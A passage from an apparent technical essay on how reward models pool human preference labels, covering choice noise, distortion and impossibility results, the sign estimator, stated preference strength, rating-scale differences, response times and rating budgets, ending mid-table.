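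All these results measure preference gaps in units of choice noise, as Thurstone did for a single observer. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that models of this kind identify utility only up to scale, so analysts usually fix the size of the noise. Dong and colleagues do this explicitly. They write each rater's probability of choosing a response as σ(gap/τ), where τ is the size of the noise, and then set τ to 1 for everyone "for simplicity".

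Fixing τ is harmless for one rater because it only sets the unit. If a rater's choices become uniformly noisier, all of that rater's fitted sensitivities shrink in the same proportion, so we can still tell whether they care twice as much about accuracy as about tone. With several raters, fixing τ makes differences in noise appear as differences in preference strength.

Suppose Dina and Emil care equally about a choice between two responses, and each has a gap of 2 on a scale that allows comparisons between them. Dina reads carefully, and her noise is 0.5. Emil is judging his two-hundredth pair of the day, and his noise is 4. Dina picks her preferred response 98% of the time, for a net vote of 0.96. Emil picks his 62% of the time, for a net vote of 0.24. If they disagree, it takes four people like Emil to outvote Dina, although each cares as much as she does.

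The effect is large even for moderate differences in care. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every gap, so a rater who was right 90% of the time is now right only 75%. The rater's net vote falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

Repeating the comparison many times would show how consistent Dina and Emil are, but not why. The example of the seventy and the thirty has the same ambiguity. When M is 3, the thirty pick B 95% of the time. Aouad and colleagues assume equal noise, so they infer that the thirty care three times as much as the seventy and B has the higher average utility. But the labels would be identical if everyone cared equally and the thirty had a third of the noise. A would then have the higher average utility, by 0.4 of the seventy's noise unit, and the pooled model would be right. Whether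 the noise unit ought to count equally for everyone is a moral question that we can't answer from the labels.

Noise also varies between pairs of responses. Someone comparing two long explanations of a tax rule may choose almost at random, even if one contains an error that would cost them a lot of money. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper, points out that random choice doesn't always mean a small gap in utility, because options can be hard to compare. The logistic model assumes that it does, so it treats a difficult comparison as an unimportant one. The paper also warns that differences between people can look like difficulty once an analyst pools their choices. When its test allowed for such differences, they were enough to explain the departures from the standard model well. Pooled labels alone therefore don't show how much of the randomness comes from difficulty.

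A developer who records who gave each label can let noise differ between raters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that multiply the difference in scores by a separate trust parameter for each rater. A reliable rater gets a large positive value, someone who answers at random gets zero, and someone who consistently gives the wrong answer gets a negative value. But these models use the same underlying scores for all raters. If the thirty opposed the seventy in the same way on many prompts, the best fit would give the thirty a negative value, and the model would count their labels for B as evidence for A. That is sensible for raters who mislabel on purpose, but the thirty sincerely want a different kind of answer.

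## What pairwise choices cannot reveal about average welfare

If every rater has the same choice noise, and one unit of it matters equally to everyone, then each response has a definite average utility and Robbins's objection no longer applies. Even then, a developer can't always tell from the labels which response has the higher average. Two groups of raters can make the same choices even though the response with the higher average utility differs between the groups.

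### Two groups with the same labels

In the divided group, taken from the earlier two-response example, seventy raters prefer Response A by a gap of 1 and thirty prefer Response B by a gap of 3. In the uniform group, all hundred raters prefer A by a gap of 0.104.

| | A's share of labels | Average utility of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6% | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 |
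| Uniform group | 52.6% | +0.1 |

Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the shares are the same however many labels there are. The pooled model gives A a lead of 0.10 in both groups, which is right for the uniform group but has the wrong sign for the divided one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled score as the utility function of a single "mythical" user whose tastes would best explain everybody's labels. That user matches every rater in the uniform group and none in the divided group.

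The same share of labels can correspond to a wide range of averages. In a construction from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, option A always gets two thirds of the labels. If every rater picks A two thirds of the time, A's average lead is 0.69. If half of the raters pick A 99.9% of the time and the other half pick it 33.4% of the time, A's average lead is 3.1.

The problem comes from the logistic function's curve. If each unit of preference gap instead added ten percentage points to the chance of choosing A, A's share in the divided group would be 50% − 0.2 × 10% = 48%, and B would correctly come out ahead. Halpern and colleagues explain that one can reliably identify the better response from labels only if choice probabilities follow a straight line. But a straight line can hold only for small gaps, since at ten points per unit a gap of 5 already makes the choice certain.

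### The impossibility results

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general result for raters who always choose the same response from a given pair. Even if a learning procedure receives unlimited labels on every pair, each from a randomly drawn rater, there is some population for which the single utility function it learns ranks responses differently from average utility. The original hundred raters give the same labels whether the thirty care twice or three times as much as the seventy, but A has the higher average utility in the first case and B in the second. A procedure that produces the same ranking whenever the labels are the same must therefore be wrong in one of the cases.

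*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to raters who waver, for any model in which the chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with the preference gap. It also asks less of the procedure, which only has to find the right ranking slightly more often than a random guess would. One of its proofs makes the strong preferences rarer and stronger at the same time:

| Raters who prefer A | Their gap | Everyone else | A's average lead | A's share of labels |
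|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | – | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10% | 10 | Indifferent | 1 | 55.0% |
| 1% | 100 | Indifferent | 1 | 50.5% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | Indifferent | 1 | 50.005% |

Further down the table, the average stays the same but the labels look more and more like coin tosses. The same happens if we start with a population that prefers B. For any fixed number of labels, we can go far enough down the table that no procedure could tell the two populations apart. This proof needs a few people with enormous preferences, which a sceptic might call unrealistic, but the example of the divided and uniform groups needs no gap larger than 3.

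Both theorems assume that labels are anonymous. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the label but which the reward model never receives. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even knowing that two labels came from the same person counts as information about the rater, so its theorem doesn't rule out methods that use such links or ask each rater for more information.

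### How much average utility a method can lose

A method that can't always find the best response might still find a fairly good one. Gölz and colleagues measure how far a method falls short using distortion, a concept from voting theory. They assume that each rater's utility for each response is between 0 and 1, and that a rater chooses X over Y with probability σ(β(u(X) − u(Y))), where σ is the logistic function and β is the choice precision, not the β in the training penalty. For each population, they divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility that the method delivers with unlimited labels. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A perfect method has a distortion of 1, and a method with a distortion of 2.5 may deliver only 40% of the highest achievable average utility.

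Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many responses. At β = 5, a rater with the largest possible gap picks the preferred response 99.3% of the time, and the bound is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or about 2.53. It is only 1.08 at β = 1, where even the largest gap produces many inconsistent choices, and it rises to 5.0 at β = 10.

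The number comes from an example with a large set of responses, one of which is special. About 2.47% of raters have a utility of 1 for the special response and 0 for all the others. The other 97.53% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. At β = 5, each minority member's expected net vote for the special response is tanh(2.5), or 0.987, and each majority member's expected net vote against it is tanh(0.025), or 0.025. The two groups' total votes cancel out, so the special response gets half of the labels against each other response. The other responses also split evenly against one another, because everyone is indifferent between them.

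Every label is therefore equally likely to go either way, so the labels don't show which response is special. That response has an average utility of 0.0247, while each of the others has 0.00975. With many responses, a method that can only guess will almost always pick one of the others, and the best response's average utility is 2.53 times as high. The ratio between the two groups' implicit weights is also 2.53, since the majority get 0.025/0.01 = 2.5 net votes per unit of utility and the minority get 0.987.

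If raters make two or more comparisons each, a method could in principle find the special response by linking each person's labels. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for any method that doesn't favour a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. To prove this, they make the minority slightly smaller, so that the response with the highest average welfare narrowly loses every vote.

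The randomness in raters' choices improves these results. The older voting literature assumes that people always choose the option they prefer, and under that assumption Borda voting has unbounded distortion. For example, a bare majority with a utility of 0.001 for one option can outvote a minority with a utility of 1 for the other. Randomness limits this damage because the votes of people with only a slight preference nearly cancel out.

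### Nash learning and pooled reward models

Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. It achieves the lowest distortion that the bound allows. Such a mix always exists because we can treat the choice as a game with the same rules for both players, in which each picks a mix and tries to win over more raters than the other.

To prove that this works, let U be average utility and ℓ be the average slope of the logistic function σ between 0 and β, which is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

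1. For any two responses, X's share of the labels against Y is at most 1/2 + β(U(X)/4 − ℓU(Y)). The 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, where it is steepest.
2. The inequality also holds for mixes of responses, because we can average both sides.
3. The Nash mix gets at least half of the labels against any mix, including the one with the highest average utility. So U(Nash)/4 − ℓU(best) can't be negative.
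4. Therefore U(best)/U(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound above.

A pooled reward model picks the response with the highest Borda score. To bound its worst case, Gölz and colleagues have to use the first inequality twice, which squares the bound and gives 6.42 at β = 5. They prove that the true worst case at this β is above 2.53 when there are at least three responses. For very large β, they prove that it is at least about β, twice the worst case for Nash learning.

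These figures apply when there is no limit on how much training can change the system. Developers normally limit how far a system can drift from its starting point, so Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best system that stays within the same limit.

| Method, at β = 5 | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least 2.53 | At least 2.53 |
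| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Pooled reward model | Above 2.53, at most 6.42 | No such cap: grows exponentially with β, or has no limit at all, depending on how the developer samples pairs |

The proof for Nash learning still holds under the limit because both players choose from the same restricted set of mixes, which includes the best one allowed. A pooled reward model does worse because the limit may rule out the responses it scores most accurately. For example, suppose 97% of raters have utilities of 0.2 for response P, 0 for Q and 1 for R, while the other 3% have a utility of 1 for Q and 0 for P and R. At β = 5, P wins 3.2% of its comparisons with R, and Q wins 3.6%. If R appears in the data 150 times as often as P or Q, these comparisons largely determine the fit, and Q gets a higher score than P even though most raters prefer P.

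Without a limit this does no harm, because R has the highest score and the highest average utility, so the system learns to write R. But if the starting model almost never writes R, and the limit stops it from learning to, the system effectively has to choose between P and Q. It picks Q, whose average utility of 0.03 is less than a sixth of P's 0.194. Larger values of β allow much worse cases. Having 150 near-copies of R would have the same effect as sampling R unusually often.

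The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and the responses the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooling can be when the two match. Milder changes in sampling can still matter. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimated political groups' utilities for answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it changed the top answer. Average utility, unlike the Borda ranking, doesn't depend on sampling. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because the leaderboard shows users new and highly ranked models more often than others.

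Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't always give the better answer. In the divided group, A gets 52.6% of the labels, so Nash learning always chooses A, as the pooled model does.

### Why the ratio is a worst case

Distortion, as Halpern and colleagues define it, measures a method's worst-case performance over every set of utilities between 0 and 1 that could have produced the labels. A distortion of 2.53 therefore means that a system could deliver as little as 40% of the achievable average utility, not that systems typically do. When all raters agree, for example, pooling picks the best response and loses no utility.

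The divided group is an intermediate case. On a scale where β is 5, gaps of 1 and 3 become 0.2 and 0.6. If everyone has a utility of 0 for the response they like less, A has an average utility of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and B has 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Pooling picks A, so the ratio is 0.18 / 0.14 ≈ 1.29. The population behind the lower bound is much more contrived, because almost everyone must be nearly indifferent and the minority must be exactly the right size. Its ratio is large, but the loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

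Experiments with simulated raters suggest that pooling usually gets most pairs right. In one experiment from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of the raters preferred long responses, a third short ones and a third medium ones. The pooled reward model agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. We can't compare this figure directly with a distortion, because it counts mistakes without measuring how much each one lowers average utility. In the college-grant example, the only mistake lowers average utility a lot.

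### When average utility and the labels agree

Pooling ranks responses by average utility under the condition from Siththaranjan and colleagues described earlier, that raters' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses. The difference between two such deviations is equally likely to favour either response, so the share of raters who prefer X to Y depends only on how far X's average is above Y's, by the same rule for every pair. A response with a higher average therefore wins a larger share against every rival, and so has a higher Borda score. This holds even if the deviations are lopsided, as long as they are lopsided in the same way for every response.

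Aouad and colleagues use a different condition, symmetry about the mean. It allows a rater's deviations to be related across responses, so someone who dislikes one blunt answer can also dislike the next. Suppose the gap between X's utility and Y's averages 0.5 in favour of X. Symmetry requires that for every rater with a gap of 2.5, which is 2 above the average, there is another with a gap of −1.5, which is 2 below it. If the average gap were zero, every rater who favoured X would be matched by one who favoured Y equally, and the labels would split evenly. Raising everyone's gap by 0.5 tips the majority towards X. The majority on each pair therefore prefers the response with the higher average utility.

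The gaps between people's utilities for the two responses must be symmetric. Aouad and colleagues' general statement requires only that each response's utilities be symmetric, which isn't enough. For example, suppose three equal groups have utilities for X that are 1 below, equal to and 1 above X's average. Their utilities for Y are, in the same order, equal to, 1 above and 1 below Y's average. Both sets of utilities are symmetric, but if X's average is 0.1 higher than Y's, the gaps are −0.9, −0.9 and 2.1, and X gets only 49% of the labels. When utility is a weighted sum of features, Aouad and colleagues do state the stronger condition that the proof requires.

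A pooled reward model can rank responses wrongly even when, on every pair, most raters prefer the response with the higher average utility. This happened in the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, where the fitted model put Y first. Aouad and colleagues show that symmetry doesn't prevent this. Their example has two features, which we can call accuracy and bluntness. Half of the raters have a sensitivity of 2 to accuracy and −1 to bluntness, and the other half have sensitivities of 0 and 1, so the averages are 1 for accuracy and 0 for bluntness. The first half have stronger preferences and therefore less variable choices, so pooling gives each unit of their utility less weight. If the differences in both features follow the same bell curve, the fitted model rewards bluntness about 0.23 times as much as accuracy, although it should give bluntness no weight.

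### The sign estimator

To avoid this error, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, the alternative loss mentioned earlier. It fits scores so that the chosen response scores higher in as many comparisons as possible. The usual loss penalises confident wrong predictions more than slightly wrong ones, but the sign estimator counts each as one mistake. Under symmetry, it recovers the average ranking because that ranking gives the fewest mistakes.

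The number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly, because a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. They prove that, under some further conditions, the error in the estimated sensitivities shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. The method recovers only the direction of the average sensitivities, so a developer still has to choose the overall scale of the scores when setting the drift penalty.

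They tested the method in the experiment described earlier, with 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of responses. For each simulated person, they fitted a utility function to GPT-4o-mini's estimates of that person's choice probabilities, using 2,880 features from another language model. They averaged these functions to get a true average for comparison. They then generated random choices from the fitted utilities and trained reward models on those choices.

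| | Standard pooled fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between fitted and true average sensitivities | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from average utility | 12–13% | About 8% |
| The same, with twelve times the variance in utilities | 18% | 11% |

An angle of 0° would be a perfect match, and 90° would mean the two lists of sensitivities were unrelated. If responses differed equally in every direction, an angle of 63° would put 35% of pairs in the wrong order. The actual share is much lower, so most of the error must be in combinations of features that rarely distinguish the responses in the data. The error could matter more for responses unlike those in the data.

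The simulated people's utilities weren't exactly symmetric, so the improvement doesn't depend on the condition holding perfectly. The sign estimator also did better than a method that kept track of which labels came from the same person, sorted people into groups and fitted a separate model to each group. That method improved on standard pooling with two groups but got worse with three or five.

### The comparisons these results assume

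All the results about average utility assume some way of comparing people. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities are between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same choice precision, so nobody's preference gap can be more than β times the noise unit. At β = 5, someone who needs the right answer about a medicine can have at most five times the gap of someone with a one-unit preference about tone. They point out that their assumption is weaker than those in earlier work on distortion, some of which stretched every person's utilities to fill the same range, because theirs allows some people to care very little about all the responses. But it still sets the same upper limit on how much anyone can care, and nobody can tell from the labels whether that limit is right.

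Unlike utilitarianism, distortion also needs a meaningful zero point. If the divided group keeps the same utility gaps but everyone has a utility of 1 for their preferred response, the seventy have 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and the thirty have 0.4 for A and 1 for B. The averages are then 0.82 for A and 0.86 for B, so the ratio falls from 1.29 to 1.05. B is still better by 0.04, and every choice probability is unchanged. Whether pooling loses a fifth of the achievable utility or a twentieth depends on how good people's lives are with the response they like less, which their choices between responses don't reveal.

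The simulated people's utilities also include a comparison of preference strength between people. If GPT-4o-mini estimates a 95% chance that one person prefers a response and a 60% chance that another does, the fitted utility gaps are about 2.9 and 0.4, so the first person's preference counts roughly seven times as much in the "true" average. This weighting is reasonable only if the estimates track how much each person cares, on the same scale for everyone. They might instead reflect how much each interview reveals about the person's tastes. In the experiment, the sign estimator recovers this average better than pooling does, but that doesn't show that the average measures anyone's welfare.

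A developer also has to decide whether average utility is the right standard. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* defends equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification, but concedes that how to combine people's rewards is "inherently a social and policy question". Robbins would have called this choice a value judgement. He could have accepted every proof about distortion, as long as its premises were stated, and still denied that a method with a distortion of 1 must be the best one to use.

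## Asking raters how strong their preferences are

Since one anonymous choice doesn't reveal how much a rater cares, developers have tried asking. For the Llama 2 chatbot, Meta's raters said whether the response they chose was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company turned these answers into a margin *m*, which was 3, 2, 1 or 0 in one version, and subtracted it inside the loss:

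loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − *m*).

When the two scores are equal, the gradient that pushes them apart has a magnitude of 0.5 under the plain loss and 0.95 with a margin of 3. With that margin, the magnitude doesn't fall to 0.5 until the chosen response's score leads by 3.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) scored the labels "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3. They compared the margin loss with one that multiplies the plain loss by the score *m*, so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels.

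Suppose the seventy raters always choose the gentle Response A and call it slightly better, while the thirty always choose the blunt Response B and call it much better.

| Loss | Pull of a "slightly better" label when scores are level | Pull of a "much better" label | Fitted lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| Multiplied by *m* | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

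Only the multiplied loss puts B ahead, because it weights each label by its stated strength and compares 30 × 3 = 90 with 70 × 1 = 70. The margin loss increases A's lead, because every label now requires a gap between the scores and more of the labels favor A. No label's pull on the scores can exceed 1, so the thirty can't win under this loss, whatever margin they state. Stated strength can change the winner only when the two groups are closer in size. For example, 45 raters who say "much better" outweigh 55 who say "slightly better", by 42.9 to 40.2.

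Both losses give more influence to people who use the ends of the scale. Suppose Gus and Fay disagree and feel equally strongly, but Gus says A is slightly better and Fay says B is much better. The plain loss gives a tie. The margin loss puts B ahead by 1, and the multiplied loss puts it ahead by 1.1, only because Fay uses stronger words.

### How developers have used stated strength

RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the accepted response in a pair higher than the other response. Wang et al.'s reward model got 91.5% with the plain loss, 91.5% with the margin loss and 92.7% with the multiplied loss. Because every pair has an accepted answer, these results don't measure whether the model gives the right weight to each person's preferences when people disagree.

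The researchers had also removed most of the disagreement before training. Three to five raters judged each pair, and their agreement on direction and strength was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar answers and averaged them. They then dropped the pair if those three answers were more than two steps apart or if the average rounded to zero. If three raters called A slightly better and two called B much better, this procedure would discard the two strong answers. That makes sense if the two raters misread the responses, but it also removes the strong minority preferences that a question about strength could have revealed.

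Lambert writes that margins never became standard practice, and that Meta dropped them for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank at larger scale. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports a higher average benchmark score for the plain loss than for several losses that adjust the margin. Some developers estimate preference strength with a model instead of asking raters. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes an INF Tech reward model trained on pairs weighted by GPT-4o's estimate of how much better the chosen response is. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate the margin from their reward model's confidence. Both methods assign one strength to each pair of responses, so they can't show that one rater cares more than another.

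### Whether people use rating scales alike

A slider lets people express finer differences. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate chatbots' responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the raters couldn't see. The researchers acknowledged that such ratings have "less interpersonal comparability than ordinal preferences". Yet one of their two measures of welfare was a model's average rating, which treats a point from one person as equal to a point from another.

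Even one person's ratings can vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in the PRISM data where someone rated the same response to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for gaps this large, so the cases don't show how common such gaps are.

The most detailed evidence on differences between people comes from research on happiness surveys. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, surveyed 3,358 American crowd workers using sliders from 0 to 100. Besides questions about their lives, respondents answered 18 calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Nine were visual, such as how dark a grey circle is, and nine asked people to rate a described situation, such as having a certain ability to remember things. Apart from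 random error, each person's ratings roughly followed

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (common-scale rating − 60),

where the common-scale rating is what respondents would report on average for the same thing. The shift had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The stretch averaged 1, and 95% of people were between 0.4 and 1.6.

The shift cancels out when we compare two responses, because someone who adds ten points to everything adds ten to both. But the stretch multiplies the gap between the two ratings, so it acts as the person's weight in an average of raw ratings. If two people both have a gap of 20 points on the common scale, one with a stretch of 0.4 reports a gap of 8 and one with a stretch of 1.6 reports 32. The second gap is 4 times the first, and a ratio of 7/3 is enough to change which response is better for the hundred raters. The stretches of people one standard deviation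 below and above the average would differ by a factor of about 1.9.

These differences are mostly stable habits. Nearly 90% of the variation in stretch persisted when the researchers surveyed people again, typically seven weeks later. Demographic characteristics explained only 14% of it, so a developer can't remove the problem by balancing raters' ages and incomes.

### What a correction assumes

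Benjamin and his co-authors use the calibration questions to correct for these habits. Their method makes four main assumptions:

1. Everyone ranks the underlying states in the same order, and one person's ratings are a straight-line function of another's.
2. Each calibration question presents the same state to everyone.
3. On average, people use the scale for their own well-being as they do for the calibration questions.
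4. Errors in the answers are independent of one another and of how much a person stretches the scale.

The correction works well for physical quantities. For example, it strengthens the relationship between people's ratings of their own height and their actual height. It is less reliable for individuals, because even 18 questions give a noisy estimate of one person's stretch. The researchers therefore correct averages and other group statistics instead.

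Adding calibration questions to a rating task would show a developer only how raters use numbers. Fay and Gus might give every grey circle the same rating and still differ in how much a blunt answer bothers them. Using a chatbot's response as the calibration question wouldn't help, because the second assumption would then require Fay and Gus to benefit equally from that response. Benjamin and his co-authors avoid calling their corrected figures "true" well-being because that would require further philosophical assumptions.

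The steps on one person's scale may also be unequal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers of a life-satisfaction scale along a line, spaced as they had understood them when answering. The average was 0.17 on an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means one step covers the whole line. The researchers then rechecked over 40,000 published estimates. Allowing for unequal steps seldom changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but it often changed the relative sizes of effects. The result for the hundred raters depends on relative size. With the multiplied loss, B wins if "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", but loses by 60 to 70 if it counts twice as much.

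### Response time

People also reveal the strength of a preference by how quickly they choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided faster when their preferences were stronger. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other until the evidence reaches a threshold.

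In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, the evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards the preferred response at a speed equal to the preference gap *d*, with random fluctuations. The person chooses when it reaches 1/2 or −1/2. This gives

chance of choosing the preferred response = σ(*d*),

average decision time = tanh(*d*/2) / (2*d*).

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater's expected net vote is tanh(*d*/2). Dividing that by the average decision time gives 2*d*, which rises linearly with the strength of the preference and has no cap. Pooling implicitly weights each unit of the rater's utility by tanh(*d*/2)/*d*. The average decision time is exactly half that weight, so dividing by it undoes the weighting.

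Response time is most informative when choices are almost certain. Raters with gaps of 5 and 10 choose their preferred response 99.3% and 99.995% of the time. Those rates are hard to tell apart, but the second rater takes half as long to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times add information when preferences are strong.

To average gaps over a divided group, a developer must divide net vote by average decision time separately for each type of rater, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation* assumes that several raters of each type share the same utilities. The method also assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. Suppose Hana has a gap of 1 but is more cautious and waits for twice as much evidence before choosing, so her thresholds are 1 and −1. She picks her preferred response 88% of the time instead of 73%, so her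 choices alone suggest a gap of 2, twice its true size. But her average decision time is 0.76 instead of 0.23, and dividing her net vote by it suggests a gap of 0.5, half its true size.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's own comparisons from fastest to slowest, so it never compares response times between people. It then fits scores so that faster choices tend to have larger gaps. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, this matched the plain method with 61–83% of the data. Response time did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of real judgements by 227 crowd workers. The researchers suggest that the workers' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, had obscured the relationship.

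They tested two other signals on the same data. Ranking each worker's choices by whether the worker called the preference clear or slight raised benchmark accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3 points. However, agreement measures how many people prefer a response, so it would treat a mild preference that everyone shares as strong. Ranking each worker's own choices avoids this problem, but it only compares the strength of one person's preferences with each other, not with other people's. Workers also gain no extra influence by calling every preference clear, because there is then nothing to rank.

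### Several answers from each rater

Developers can also learn more from ordinary choices if they record which answers came from the same person. The divided and uniform groups from the previous section both choose A 52.6% of the time, but developers can tell them apart by having each rater judge the pair twice, without remembering the first answer. About 70% of the divided group give the same answer both times, compared with 50% of the uniform group.

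Halpern and colleagues describe two papers that go further by assuming that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Under additional conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how these weights are distributed in the population. In the first paper, raters' choices vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the strengths of their preferences can be compared if everyone's choices are equally noisy. In the second, raters always choose the response they prefer, so their choices can show only how each person trades one feature off against another, not how strongly they care.

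Another option is to ask raters to pick the best of three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that utilities for the responses jointly follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, choices among three responses determine the whole distribution apart from a common unit and each person's zero point. This includes how the utilities are correlated, for instance whether people who like one blunt answer also like another, which choices between pairs can't show. The apparent comparison between people comes from the bell curve assumption. We could multiply the utilities of just the thirty by ten without changing any choice, and only that assumption would rule out the result.

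Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. They assume that the response's utility follows a bell curve, so if it counts as acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, its average utility is at the "good" threshold and the standard deviation equals the distance between the thresholds. With a group of raters, this method compares both levels of utility and gains in utility, but only if "acceptable" and "good" mark the same levels for everyone. In their experiments, the answers came from other reward models and language models acting as judges.

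### Exaggeration and fixed budgets

Raters have a reason to exaggerate their preferences if the stated strength affects the result. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that users of online rating systems may give extreme ratings to pull the overall result towards their own view. Suppose a developer adds up the gaps the hundred raters report on a slider. If the seventy honestly report 10 points for A and the thirty honestly report 40 for B, B wins by 1,200 to 700. The seventy can reverse this by reporting 100 each. If the thirty also report 100 each, A wins by 7,000 to 3,000, the same result as a majority vote. Paid crowd workers who will never use the system have little reason to exaggerate, but users who rate their own chatbot have more.

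Park and his co-authors let each rater divide a total of 1 among the possible answers to each question. This limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. If the seventy honestly give 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while the thirty give everything to B, B wins with an average of 0.58. The seventy can still make A win by giving it everything. The researchers therefore use an idea from auction theory and charge raters a cost, set so that each rater does best by answering honestly. Their proof assumes that a rater's satisfaction equals how close the group's result is to the rater's own opinion, minus the cost. Cost thus becomes the common unit for comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

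A budget that covers many questions discourages exaggeration in another way, because points a rater uses on one question are unavailable for the others. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 points to divide between two questions, one about the brother's debt and the other about a dose of medicine. Assume for the moment that we know their preference gaps on a common scale, and that both divide their points in proportion to those gaps.

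| | Gap on debt | Gap on medicine | Points on debt | Points on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | 4 | 12 | 25 | 75 |

If they disagree about the debt, Ana wins 50 to 25, although Ben cares four times as much. The budget gives Ana's total utility of 2 the same weight as Ben's 16, so each unit of her utility counts eight times as much as one of his. A fixed budget is therefore a rule for comparing people, under which everyone's preferences have the same total strength over the questions asked.

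The rule's results also depend on which questions the developer includes. If we add a third question on which Ben has a gap of 16 and Ana is indifferent, Ben's points on the debt fall to 12.5 and Ana's stay at 50, though neither has changed their mind about the debt. Raters can also misstate their preferences. If Ben expects to get his way on the medicine without putting any points on it, he can put all 100 on the debt and outweigh Ana there too.

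## The defence that every label counts equally

Asking raters how much they care always requires assuming how one person's answer compares with another's. A developer could stop trying to measure strength and instead defend pooling as a vote, in which each label is one vote for one response, whoever gave it and however strongly they felt. On this view, the thirty raters who wanted the blunt answer can't complain about losing to the seventy, because the developer counted their labels the same way as everyone else's. This defence should appeal to someone who accepts Robbins's argument, since it makes no claim about whose satisfaction is greater.

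The defence still needs an argument for giving each label one vote. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, so even a developer who hoped to stay neutral has chosen a rule. The best argument for the one-vote rule comes from a theorem that compares pooling to a lottery.

### Following a randomly drawn labeller

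Wojtowicz and colleagues compare a pooled model with a lottery. When a question has two possible responses, the lottery randomly picks one of the people who labelled it and gives the response that person chose. They prove that the pooled model gives every person the same expected welfare as the lottery under three assumptions: each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the response; users ask the same questions that raters judged, in the same proportions; and the system picks each response with the probability that the reward model predicts.

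Suppose the seventy prefer A by a gap of 1, the thirty prefer B by a gap of 3, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. The table shows each person's expected gain compared with a system that picks A or B by tossing a coin.

| How the system answers | Chance of A | Each of the seventy | Each of the thirty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.10 |
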